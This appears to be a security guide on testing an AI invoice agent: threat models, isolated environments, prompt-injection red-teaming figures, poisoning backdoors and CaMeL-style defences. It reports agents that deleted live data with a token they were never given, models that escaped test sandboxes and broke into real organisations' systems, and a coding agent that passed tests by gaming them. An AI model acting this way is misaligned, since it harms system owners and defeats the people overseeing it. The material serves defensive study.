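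PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*). An agent from the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, Jer Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

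PocketOS had a separate test environment, but it had left a token for production where the agent could reach it, so the missing layer was identity. Crane, the company's founder, had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately, which made the mistake worse.

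Crane wrote that customers couldn't limit what a Railway token could do. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, though he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. If Crane is right, the only protection was to keep the token away from the agent; otherwise, a narrower token would have worked too.

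Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and that his newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says Railway also had off-site backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane wrote this before Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, no matter how the command is sent.

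A third deletion followed in October 2026, when an agent reportedly erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition's upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. If so, the missing protection was again at the identity layer, where the agent needed an account that could not delete finished work.

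An isolated environment can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's live systems, according to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026). Other AI developers disclosed escapes in the following weeks, and TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) attributes several of the incidents to unintended openings, such as internet access.

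Every permitted connection affects how isolated the environment is, including those that staff regard as routine infrastructure. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* passes on the advice to restrict outgoing connections to what is necessary. An organisation can apply this by recording why the system needs each connection, what can pass through it and who is responsible for it. It should close any connection that nobody can explain.

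### An environment for the invoice agent

The manufacturer rents its model from a supplier and runs the agent software itself. Its environment could look like this:

| Layer | What the manufacturer builds | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One outside destination, the model supplier; no outgoing email; links in messages don't open | Confidential data reaches the supplier |
| Computing | A new virtual machine for each test run, with all software already installed | A flaw in the virtual machine software exposes the host |
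| Identity | An account that exists only on the test systems and expires after each run | An attacker misuses the agent's rights within the test |
| Data | Masked copies of three months of emails, orders and supplier records | Names and prices remain in the text of emails |
| Tools | Searches on read-only copies; a simulated payment queue | The simulated queue accepts something the real one would refuse |
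| Records | Logs on another machine; an off switch outside the virtual machine | Nobody reads the logs |

The agent never connects to the real mailbox. A separate program, with no AI in it, copies the emails, masks them, and places them in the environment. That program needs a password for the real mailbox, so it runs outside the virtual machine and accepts no requests from the agent.

Attachments need more care because masking a PDF usually means opening it, and a malicious file could attack the program that opens it. The manufacturer should do this work in a separate virtual machine and start with invoices that its own staff made up. It can add real attachments once it has a reliable way to mask them.

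The purchase-order search and the supplier look-up use copies that the agent's account can read but not change. The simulated queue accepts a payee, an amount and an account number, applies the same format checks as the real queue, and sends nothing to the bank. It also needs to refuse some payments so that testers can see how the agent reacts.

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in an invoice that tells the agent to send the supplier price list to an outside address. The agent may well follow it. But the agent has no email tool, and if it tries to connect to the address directly, the network blocks the connection and the log records the attempt. The testers learn that the agent is vulnerable without the price list leaving the environment.

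Clerks could also connect the agent to production without anyone changing a setting. If the agent matches invoices well, a busy clerk may start copying its proposed payments into the live queue to save typing. The manufacturer can guard against this by using substitute account numbers that pass the format checks but belong to no real account. A payment copied from the test then fails at the bank, which alerts the finance department to the copying.

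## How the system's security is tested

Security validation begins with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system and what they want. Testers turn each threat into a test with a pass mark, run the tests in the isolated environment, fix what failed and test again. In *Building Security-First AI Applications*, a guide from the consultancy NCC Group, Brauchler (2025) recommends a threat model for every AI project before it goes into production. He thinks companies often test for bias but neglect what an attacker could do with the system's abilities, such as deleting user accounts.

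### From threats to pass marks

The manufacturer can start from a published catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest two, the OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS. A catalogue helps testers remember known techniques, but it doesn't cover the manufacturer's own suppliers and clerks. The finance staff should therefore help write the threat model, because they know which suppliers often change banks and which invoices nobody reads closely.

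Five tests cover the main threats to the invoice agent:

| Test | Attacker and aim | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | An intruder who wants a way into the company's network | Attack the software around the model and look for a way out of the environment | No serious flaw left open; no connection except to the model supplier |
| Forged invoice | A fraudster who can email the mailbox and wants money | Send invoices that try to change the payee, amount or account | No false payment in the simulated queue; at least 95% of honest invoices still reach it |
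| Price list | A supplier who wants to know its rivals' prices | Plant marked records and try to get them out | No marked record in anything a supplier could see |
| Borrowed authority | A warehouse worker who may ask about deliveries but may not prepare payments | Ask the agent for things the worker's own account can't do | The agent's tools refuse every such request |
| Parts | Someone who tampered with a component before the manufacturer got it | Compare every model, file and add-on with an approved list | No part of unknown origin and no unexplained change |

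The manager who will accept or refuse the residual risk should agree the pass marks before testing starts. After weeks of work, a team will be tempted to call whatever result it got good enough.

Passing the forged-invoice test depends on what reaches the queue, so the agent can believe a forged email and still pass if another part of the system stops the payment. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection, so requiring that the model never be fooled would either keep the agent out of production permanently or encourage testers to stop testing after a clean result.

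The test also counts honest invoices because otherwise an agent could pass by rejecting everything. The manufacturer chose the figure of 95% based on how many invoices its clerks could handle by hand, since no standard sets one.

### Testing the barriers first

The perimeter test is mostly an ordinary penetration test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find flaws before criminals do. They examine the login page, the program that opens PDFs, the accounts and their permissions, and the connections between the agent software and the databases. The work requires little knowledge of AI, and many security firms sell it.

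Testers check the isolation first, because a leak in it would make all the later tests dangerous. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own security evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from within an outside company's evaluation environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Each case involved a different organisation.

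Those evaluations tested hacking skills, which the invoice agent doesn't need, but a model that has such skills may break out of its environment in other kinds of test too if it finds an opening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Before starting the agent, the manufacturer should therefore use a simple program to try every route out of the agent's environment. It should also have someone watch the network logs during the tests.

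The testers should also take the model's place and send hostile requests straight to the agent's tools, as if an attacker already controlled everything the model wrote. For example, they could put a database command in the purchase-order search or submit a negative amount to the payment queue. This takes no skill at deceiving a model, and it shows whether the application stays secure after a prompt injection succeeds, which Brauchler thinks most organisations can't say with confidence. Any tool that fails needs repair, even if the model later does well.

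### Known attacks and attackers who adapt

The forged-invoice test is a form of red teaming, which means having people or programs attack a system to test it. The easiest way to red-team is with a fixed test set, a collection of attacks written in advance. Anyone can run the set overnight and compare the result with last month's.

The best-known set of tests for agents is *AgentDojo*, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack, and gives the agent tools in each. The agent gets a legitimate task, such as checking the reviews of a Paris hotel and booking it if the rating is high enough. The testers hide an instruction to do something else in the material the agent reads, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. Several of the later experiments were based on *AgentDojo*.

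Its weakness is that developers can prepare for attacks they have already seen. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, measured how much this matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting such attacks. The strongest attack in *AgentDojo* succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

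The model hadn't changed between the two measurements, so the 11% had mostly reflected the age of the attacks. The team had written the new attacks for the office setting, but they also worked in the other three. A fraudster could therefore practise on a home-made invoice agent and have a fair chance of success against the manufacturer's.

CAISI also found that, across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, because the model doesn't respond the same way every time. The average doesn't show the large differences between tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The manufacturer should likewise send each forged invoice many times, and report changed bank accounts separately from smaller errors such as a wrong date.

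A much larger experiment followed in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports on a public competition with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, trying to make the agents break their rules. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

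Attacks placed in documents and other outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7%. When the attacker's aim was a forbidden action, the gap was wider, at 36.8% against 4.2%. The higher rates are a concern for the invoice agent, which gets nearly all its input from outsiders.

The success rate depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The competition's overall rate was 12.7% of sessions but only about 3.4% of attempts (62,000 successes in 1.8 million). Both numbers are correct, so a supplier could quote the smaller one to reassure a customer.

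The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer, so the manufacturer can't assume a more expensive model will do better on the forged-invoice test.

Choosing a model carefully still helps. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded against every model at least once, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models usually worked on the less resistant ones too, and the reverse was less common. A tester with little time could therefore start with attacks that have worked on the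 more resistant models.

### Why defences fail under adaptive attack

Companies often add a defence to the model, such as a filter that scans incoming text, and rely on its published test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 such defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported attack success rates near zero.

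The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker, either a person or a program, tried an attack, observed how the system responded, changed the attack and tried again. Some of the programs used a second model to suggest improvements, and kept the versions that came closest to working. These methods were already known, but the original tests had mostly used old attack texts, or automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence being tested.

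The differences were large for every type of defence. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special symbols. *AgentDojo*'s own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against it and a similar defence, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. The researchers kept each defence's original test conditions where they could, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

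The test attackers had advantages that real attackers may lack, so real attackers would probably succeed less often than the tests suggest. The test attackers had plenty of computing power, and against the filters, the search program could see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt. A fraudster who emails the manufacturer may learn only whether the money arrives, though they can also buy the same filter and practise on it. But the study also included a competition in which more than 500 people, with only limited feedback, collectively succeeded on every one of a selected group of tasks and defences. The automated search succeeded on that group 69% of the time.

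Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defences. The manufacturer should do the same, telling its testers how the account check works and what the filter looks for. If they succeed only with that knowledge, the manufacturer has found a weakness it can fix before someone else finds it.

Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models so that the company can fix them before release. OpenAI also says that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too high for the tests to be useful for comparing them. A good result on a public test set is therefore weak evidence of security in 2026. Such a set is still useful for quickly checking that a change hasn't brought back an old weakness.

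Many evaluations use a second model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues found that these judges can be fooled too. The manufacturer can avoid this problem in the forged-invoice test by using a simple program to compare every line in the simulated queue with a list of the payments that should be there.

### The success rates that developers publish

Developers release each major model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety test results. Some cards now report how often prompt injection attacks succeed. The figures below come from news reports on Anthropic's cards. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and the coding results for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the comparison with Opus 5.

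| Model | Setting | Extra safeguards | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | No | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | No | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | No | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Yes | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | No | 1 | 7.03% |
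| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Yes | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | – | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | – | 15 | 2.0% |

Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, describes prompt-injection resistance as the model's largest gain in agent safety. Mythos 5.1, released in September, was then Anthropic's most robust model on an outside benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included, but warned that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

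OpenAI reports how often its model resists attacks instead of how often attacks succeed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against attacks in outside content. The second score is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' invoices, and it means about 2.9% of those attacks got through. That rate can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, which comes from a different test with 15 attempts.

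These figures can't replace a test of the manufacturer's own system. The rate for Opus 4.6 was 0% in one setting and 78.6% in another, and neither setting was a mailbox of invoices connected to a payment queue. Some of the rates were also measured with safeguards that the developer runs in its own products, and a customer that builds its own agent has to find out which of those safeguards it gets.

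Benchmarks may also leave out the attack that matters most to the customer. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. So although Mythos 5.1 did best on the injection benchmark, it may be easier to fool with an email saying that the finance department has approved a new bank account. A manufacturer that switched to it because of the benchmark could make its agent worse at its job.

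Different tests can also find weaknesses that standard ones miss. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells AI security, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but one reproducible attack is enough to disprove a claim of immunity.

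System cards are still useful for shortlisting models. If one model fails ten times as often as another on the same test with the same number of attempts, the manufacturer has a good reason to start with the one that fails less often.

### Leaks and borrowed authority

For the price-list test, the testers add invented suppliers with distinctive prices to the copied records. They then send invoices designed to get the agent to reveal those prices, and check whether the prices appear in anything a supplier could see.

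The environment's network blocks the obvious ways to leak information, so the testers have to look for less obvious ones, such as the short reference on a bank payment, which the recipient can read. If the manufacturer's agent writes that reference, a supplier could persuade it to include a rival's price. Searching the references for the exact price would miss a number written out in words, so someone should also read a sample of them.

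Leaks of this kind can happen without the user doing anything. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data this way. When CAISI extended *AgentDojo*, its additions included bulk data theft, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. CAISI frequently got the agent to follow such instructions.

The borrowed-authority test looks for what security staff call a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with few rights can trick into using its greater rights for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the term to their procurement agent example. They cite an email assistant that can write to any inbox as another case of excessive permissions.

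The testers make an account for each kind of employee who can use the agent. From a warehouse worker's account, for example, they ask the agent to show a supplier's bank details, raise the amount on an invoice and queue a payment. Then they try each action directly from the same account. Any action that fails directly but works through the agent is a finding. They should also withdraw an employee's rights halfway through a task to see whether the agent keeps using the old permissions.

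The system passes only if its tools block the request, because a refusal by the model is less dependable. In Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, run without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, and the two results may well be connected. A permission check in the payment tool works the same way whichever model the manufacturer uses.

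### Checking the parts, and why backdoors get through

The parts test starts with a list of everything in the system, including the model, software libraries, add-on tools and any data used to adjust the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of trusted components and allowing only tools and versions on an approved list. They warn about attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones. Testers should also read each tool's description, because agents tend to favor tools with persuasive descriptions.

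The testers compute each file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one the publisher lists. A match shows that the manufacturer has the file the publisher released. This check can't find a backdoor that someone planted during training, because the publisher's file would already contain it.

Planting a backdoor in a model may take less poisoned data than researchers had assumed. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They mixed a few poisoned documents into the training text, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase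 appeared in their input.

About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. One hundred documents didn't work reliably. Many people had expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to poison. The experiment used a harmless behaviour and models far smaller than today's best, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred documents could teach a leading model something subtle, like changing one bank account number.

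Testers can't find such a backdoor by trying phrases. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible triggers, and a tester who tried a thousand every second would need nearly 4,000 years to try them all. The tester would also have to notice when a phrase had triggered the backdoor, and a false account number in the correct format looks like any other.

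Newer methods examine the model's files. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft present a scanner that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. It gets the model to repeat fragments of those examples, then looks for phrases that disturb the model's internal processing in a characteristic way. It can reconstruct working triggers without knowing them in advance. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same response.

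The scanner might detect a backdoor that always substitutes the same account number, but a company that rents its model can't run the scanner. The published results also come from backdoors that researchers planted, and Nasr and colleagues list backdoor defences among those that slightly modified versions of known attacks have repeatedly broken. The manufacturer can ask its supplier what scanning it does, but checking account numbers outside the model gives more protection, because that check stops a false payment whether the cause was a backdoor, a forged email or a misreading.

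### Fixing and testing again

Suppose the manufacturer runs all five tests. The system passes the parts and borrowed-authority tests. In the perimeter test, the testers find a known flaw in the PDF reader. In the price-list test, a marked price turns up in a payment reference. In the forged-invoice test, 14 of 200 forged invoices lead to a payment to the fraudster's account in the simulated queue.

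The quickest repair would be a new sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to ignore claims that somebody has approved a new account. The 14 emails would probably fail the next day, but a tester who reworded them might well succeed. When Nasr and colleagues tested defences that rely on better instructions, they saw no measurable difference between the attacks that worked with the defence and those that worked without it.

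The manufacturer makes the repairs outside the model instead. It updates the PDF reader. A small program now checks the format of the invoice number and writes the payment reference from that number alone. Another program compares each account number with the supplier records and holds the payment if the two don't match.

Then the testers run all five tests again, because a repair can break something that used to work. They also write new attacks aimed at the repairs. One attack reveals a flaw that rerunning the old 200 invoices would not have. It sends an invoice from a company that isn't in the supplier records. The new check finds no account to compare, treats that as no difference, and lets the payment into the queue.

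After the manufacturer changes the check to hold any payment without a matching record, a third round produces no false payments. But only 91% of the honest invoices reach the queue, below the pass mark of 95%, because the supplier records are out of date and the check holds payments to companies that have changed banks. The manager who set the pass mark could lower it, but the manufacturer instead has clerks telephone those suppliers and correct the records. In the next round, 96% of the honest invoices reach the queue.

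## How much the tests can prove

Suppose the last round of the forged-invoice test used 200 forgeries, and none led to a false payment. The result could be luck. If each forgery had a 1% chance of succeeding, all 200 would still fail about 13% of the time.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. For more than about 30 attempts, that probability is 5% when p is close to 3/n. If all n attempts fail, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. For 300 attempts, that limit is 1%.

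A fraudster can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Clean attempts in the test | Success rate could still be as high as | Chance, at that rate, that one of 100 tries succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

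The true rate may be far below these limits, but the test alone can't show that. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a fraudster could try 100 times, although a clerk might notice.

Medical researchers use the same 3/n rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The forged-invoice test is thorough, because a program compares every queued payment with a list. The price-list test is less thorough, since a price could leak in a form that nobody searched for.

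Repeating an old attack adds less evidence than trying a new one. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested an agent on simulated banking tasks. They chose 47 combinations of task and attack where the attack had a realistic chance, and ran each one three times. With two of the three models, the agent resisted all 141 attacks. The researchers counted these as 47 results because runs of the same combination aren't independent, and the upper end of their 95% interval for the attack success rate was 7.6%. With 141 independent results, the same formula would have given about 2.7%. If the manufacturer's 200 forgeries are really 20 designs sent ten times each, its limit could be anywhere from 1.5% to about 14%, depending on how much the agent's response varies between runs.

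However many attempts the testers make, the 3/n bound applies only to attacks like the ones they sampled, in the same proportions. A fraudster looks for a forgery that works and sends it again, rather than picking at random from the testers' collection. In the manufacturer's second round of testing, for example, the old 200 forgeries alone would have suggested a success rate below 1.5%, even though invoices from unlisted companies would have got through almost every time.

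Skilled attackers can provide better evidence than a long list of old attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of a clean result, in which every attack fails, by how much more likely it is with an acceptable system than with a dangerous one. Suppose a test team would break into 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break into a system, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. Now suppose each prompt on a fixed list succeeds 0.1% of the time against a dangerous system and 0.05% against an acceptable one. About 4,400 of these prompts would all have to fail to provide the same evidence. If the team would break into 90% of dangerous and acceptable systems alike, its failure to break into one is not evidence that the system is acceptable.

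Those rates are illustrative, and a manufacturer won't know the real rates for the test team it hires. But it can first ask the team to attack a deliberately weakened copy of the agent. If the team can't break that copy, its failure to break the real agent provides little reassurance.

Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. By Kaur's method, a run of 520 prompts with no failures favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur concludes that for the rarest and most harmful failures, developers should stop asking for longer tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

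### Whether the results carry over to live use

The isolated environment also differs from the live one. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, treat a sandbox as a bounded experiment, which they write as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). For the invoice agent, the letters would stand for the following:

- U is the agent itself.
- E is its surroundings, meaning the copied records and the simulated payment queue.
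- B is the boundary that isolates them.
- C is the range of invoices the testers can send.
- M is the measurement, including the logs and the check of the queue.
- I is the means of intervening, such as the off switch.
- A is the saved record of the tests.
- R is the risk that remains.

The experiment directly supports only a claim about itself, such as "none of these forgeries put a false payment in the simulated queue". The manufacturer wants to make a claim about the live queue. Singh and colleagues list six kinds of assumption that connect the two:

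| Assumption | What it means for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | The copied records and simulated queue behave like the live ones wherever the difference could matter |
| Coverage | The forgeries include the kinds that fraudsters will send |
| Observability | The logs and the queue check would reveal a false payment |
| Containment | The agent can't cause harm outside the environment during the tests |
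| Transfer | There is a good reason to expect similar results with live mail |
| Governance | Somebody with authority reviews the records before deciding |

The researchers then grade the evidence as strong, moderate, weak or absent on each of fifteen dimensions, such as reproducibility and containment. They count unclear evidence as absent. A claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. They write this as L(D) = min e(d), where D is the claim, e(d) is the grade on dimension d, and the minimum covers every dimension that the claim needs.

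One example is an agent that does well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two simulated environments for agents that use tools. The tests can get strong grades for observability and reproducibility if they have complete logs and repeatable tasks. But if nobody has shown that permission limits would contain the agent on real accounts, there is no evidence that it is safe to use on them. The tests still support a claim about how well the agent completes tasks in the simulation.

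The invoice agent has a similar problem because its test inbox is cleaner than the real one. It contains masked emails, but staff made up the invoices because the manufacturer can't yet mask real attachments reliably. The live mailbox also receives photographed invoices, long forwarded threads and bills in other languages. The manufacturer could reasonably grade its evidence strong for observability and reproducibility, moderate for the range of attacks, and weak for transfer to live mail. Its claim that the agent is secure on the live mailbox is then weak too, and sending another 3,000 forgeries to the test inbox would not strengthen it.

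The manufacturer could make the test inbox messier, starting with invoices that staff print, crumple and photograph. Or it could limit its claim to typed PDF invoices and have a simple program send everything else to a clerk. That would automate less of the work, but the agent would handle only the kind of invoice the testers tried. The manufacturer can't raise the grade by leaving out of the calculation how well the test results transfer to live mail, because its claim about live mail depends on that transfer.

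These grades are judgements, and two reviewers could disagree about what counts as moderate. Singh and colleagues don't present an experiment showing that systems with better grades have fewer incidents. They also warn that strong grades on every dimension don't prove that the evidence as a whole is sufficient. The rule is most useful for choosing what to test next.

Even a mathematical proof depends on assumptions of this kind. Krentsel and colleagues note that a proof can show only that a program meets its written requirements in a simplified model of the world. They describe a coding agent that had to speed up a data store. It made the store six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the tests' predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down the requirement that a data store must store what its users give it. The manufacturer may have missed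 an equally obvious requirement. For instance, none of its five tests checks what happens when a supplier sends the same invoice twice.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues suspect that this is why Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a benchmark based on *AgentDojo*.

### Is validation "nearly impossible"?

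The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say gaps in current evaluations make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". They explain that results may change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios, and only partly reflect live conditions. If they are right about every kind of validation, the manufacturer can never properly end the ringfence.

But the same agencies recommend using evaluations to decide when to give agents more access, which makes sense only if tests can support some decisions. The agencies' objection is convincing against a general claim that an agent is secure, but much less so against a narrow claim such as "the system will not queue a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier records". Programmers can read the code that enforces this rule and test it with every kind of missing or mismatched account they can think of.

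An organisation can also restrict what the system can do, so that its safety doesn't depend on how the model behaves. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action.

With such a restriction in place, the manufacturer no longer has to show that the model recognises forgeries, but it does have to show that the account check works and that nobody can get round it. Singh and colleagues warn that such a safeguard needs its own evidence and may share a weakness with the system it guards. The account check, for example, fails if a fraudster can get the purchasing department's agent to change the supplier records.

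### How CaMeL limits a deceived model

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a 2025 design from Google DeepMind that applies this approach to agents in general. It uses two models and keeps one of them away from untrusted text. An invoice agent built this way would work as follows:

1. The finance department asks for payments for the day's invoices. A "privileged" model reads this request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never sees the suppliers' emails.
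2. A "quarantined" model reads the emails and extracts the supplier, order number, amount and account number. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, labels each extracted value with its source and with who may read it. Any value calculated from a labelled one inherits the label.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy that programmers wrote, and allows or blocks the action.

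An instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the invoice. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return a false account number, which the labels and policies are meant to catch. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source.

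That rule would stop the forged invoice, but it would also stop every honest one, because invoices arrive in suppliers' emails, which are untrusted. The manufacturer needs an exception. An ordinary program could accept the account number only if it matches the supplier records, and the amount only if it matches the purchase order. Garby and colleagues use "endorsement" to mean marking an untrusted value as trusted. CaMeL can enforce the manufacturer's rules, but the manufacturer still has to decide what makes an invoice trustworthy.

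### What the restrictions cost

Estimates of how many tasks agents can complete with CaMeL differ widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate on *AgentDojo*, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes task performance with CaMeL as comparable to performance without it. Later experiments found larger losses in task performance.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on *AgentDojo*'s 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. Without the security policies, it completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with both. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide, but the researchers attribute the drop to policies so strict that they make many of the tasks impossible.

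Keeping the two models apart reduces task completion even without any policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the policies off and tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that several agents complete together. Completion was an average of 21.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary agents across five models, and 13.4 points lower for the two strongest. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before it sees what the tools return, so the researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output. Better models seem to cope with this more easily, but they still can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

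CaMeL also roughly doubles the number of model calls, according to Tallam and Miller. The resulting delay could annoy customers in a live chat, but it would hardly matter for a payment queue that a clerk releases once a day.

The manufacturer could probably avoid much of the cost. A general assistant needs a new program for each request, whereas the invoice agent does the same job every day. Programmers could write its program once, test it, and use a model only to extract values from the emails. The agent would be less flexible, so clerks would have to handle the invoices that the program doesn't cover.

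### Later criticism and improvements

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak. Suppose a program changes a public variable only when a customer's balance is below some threshold. If the balance is higher, the program skips the change, and CaMeL's interpreter doesn't mark the variable as secret. The program can then send the variable to an outsider, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high.

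CaMeL can also leak information when it retries a failed program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret, and CaMeL doesn't track labels in the software that handles retries. An attacker who makes the agent retry many times could learn the whole secret one bit at a time.

To prevent such leaks, Garby and colleagues built a programming language in which every value carries a label. They have a computer-checked proof that, without endorsements, untrusted data can't influence trusted results and secrets can't influence public ones. Their agent practises in an artificial world until its program runs, and only then uses real data, so error messages from the real data can't influence the program.

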